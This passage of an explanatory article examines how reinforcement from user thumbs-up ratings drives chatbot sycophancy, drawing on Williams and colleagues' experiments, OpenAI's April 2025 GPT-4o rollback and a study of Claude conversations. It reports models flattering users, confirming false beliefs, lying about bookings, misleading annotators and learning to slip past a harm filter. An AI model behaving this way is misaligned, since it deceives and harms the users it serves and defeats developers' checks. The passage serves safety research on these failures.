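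A statistically consistent method would converge to this behaviour. With little data, a model has to generalise from one user to another, which may protect the few vulnerable users. With more data it can tell users apart, so its responses to the vulnerable ones get worse even as its estimate of p+ improves. A consistent method does not overstate their approval, since one round can multiply a response's probability by at most 1/t. The rise from 8% to 88% comes from repeating the procedure.

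Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic, such as the booking tool that always fails and the users who have a good experience after taking harmful advice. They argue that the results matter as long as a few real users give this kind of feedback.

### Evidence from real users

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among the update's changes an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

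OpenAI does not blame the thumbs data alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Because the changes were released together, we can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. Users' approval also failed as a safety check. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

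*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to examine more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution story or by scripting every message to a romantic partner. Conversations of all three kinds had a higher rate of thumbs-up than average.

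The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had actually occurred. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, but those who had acted or judged against their own values gave far fewer, and many expressed regret.

These results compare different conversations rather than different responses to the same prompt. People who ask for personal advice may rate responses more generously, although the pattern held across subject areas. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly criticises earlier research as mostly observational and unable to separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. Even the most common kind of severe case occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary Claude conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found that a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses,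 neither encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour much. Raw thumbs data therefore seem riskier than the signals developers normally use.

### Other judges, later judgments and mixed signals

One remedy is to use expert labellers. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it cannot exploit one person's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that annotators share. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead annotators about factual and programming questions. Experts also have their own preferences, and Han and colleagues object that annotators who follow written guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

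Another option is to ask users later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome of the chatbot's advice before they judge it, so that the chatbot gains less by raising false hopes. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The Claude data suggest that asking later would help with actions people come to regret, but not with false beliefs, because people who hold them don't know anything is wrong.

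Developers can also filter the good pile. This multiplies each response's approval probability by its chance of passing the filter. If the filter passed 2% of the harmful encouragement in the earlier example and 90% of the sound advice, one round would reduce encouragement from 1% to 0.2% instead of raising it to 8%. But harmful responses that the filter doesn't recognise keep their full approval probability. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini veto harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed.

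Mixing in other training signals has similar limits. Williams and colleagues added standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, with little effect on harmful behaviour, probably because those examples answered different prompts. The added data did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the problem before the data was added. At Meta, the model trained with a low weight on hearts got 9.7% more of them and lost 4% of its helpfulness score, while the one trained with a high weight lost 16%. Han and colleagues suggest making high helpfulness a condition for the reward instead of adding the two scores, so that popularity could not make up for a useless answer.

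*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes preventing training from increasing the model's agreement with users' stated opinions, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce. To use such a constraint, the developer has to identify and measure the harm in advance. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, but its release process had no test for it.
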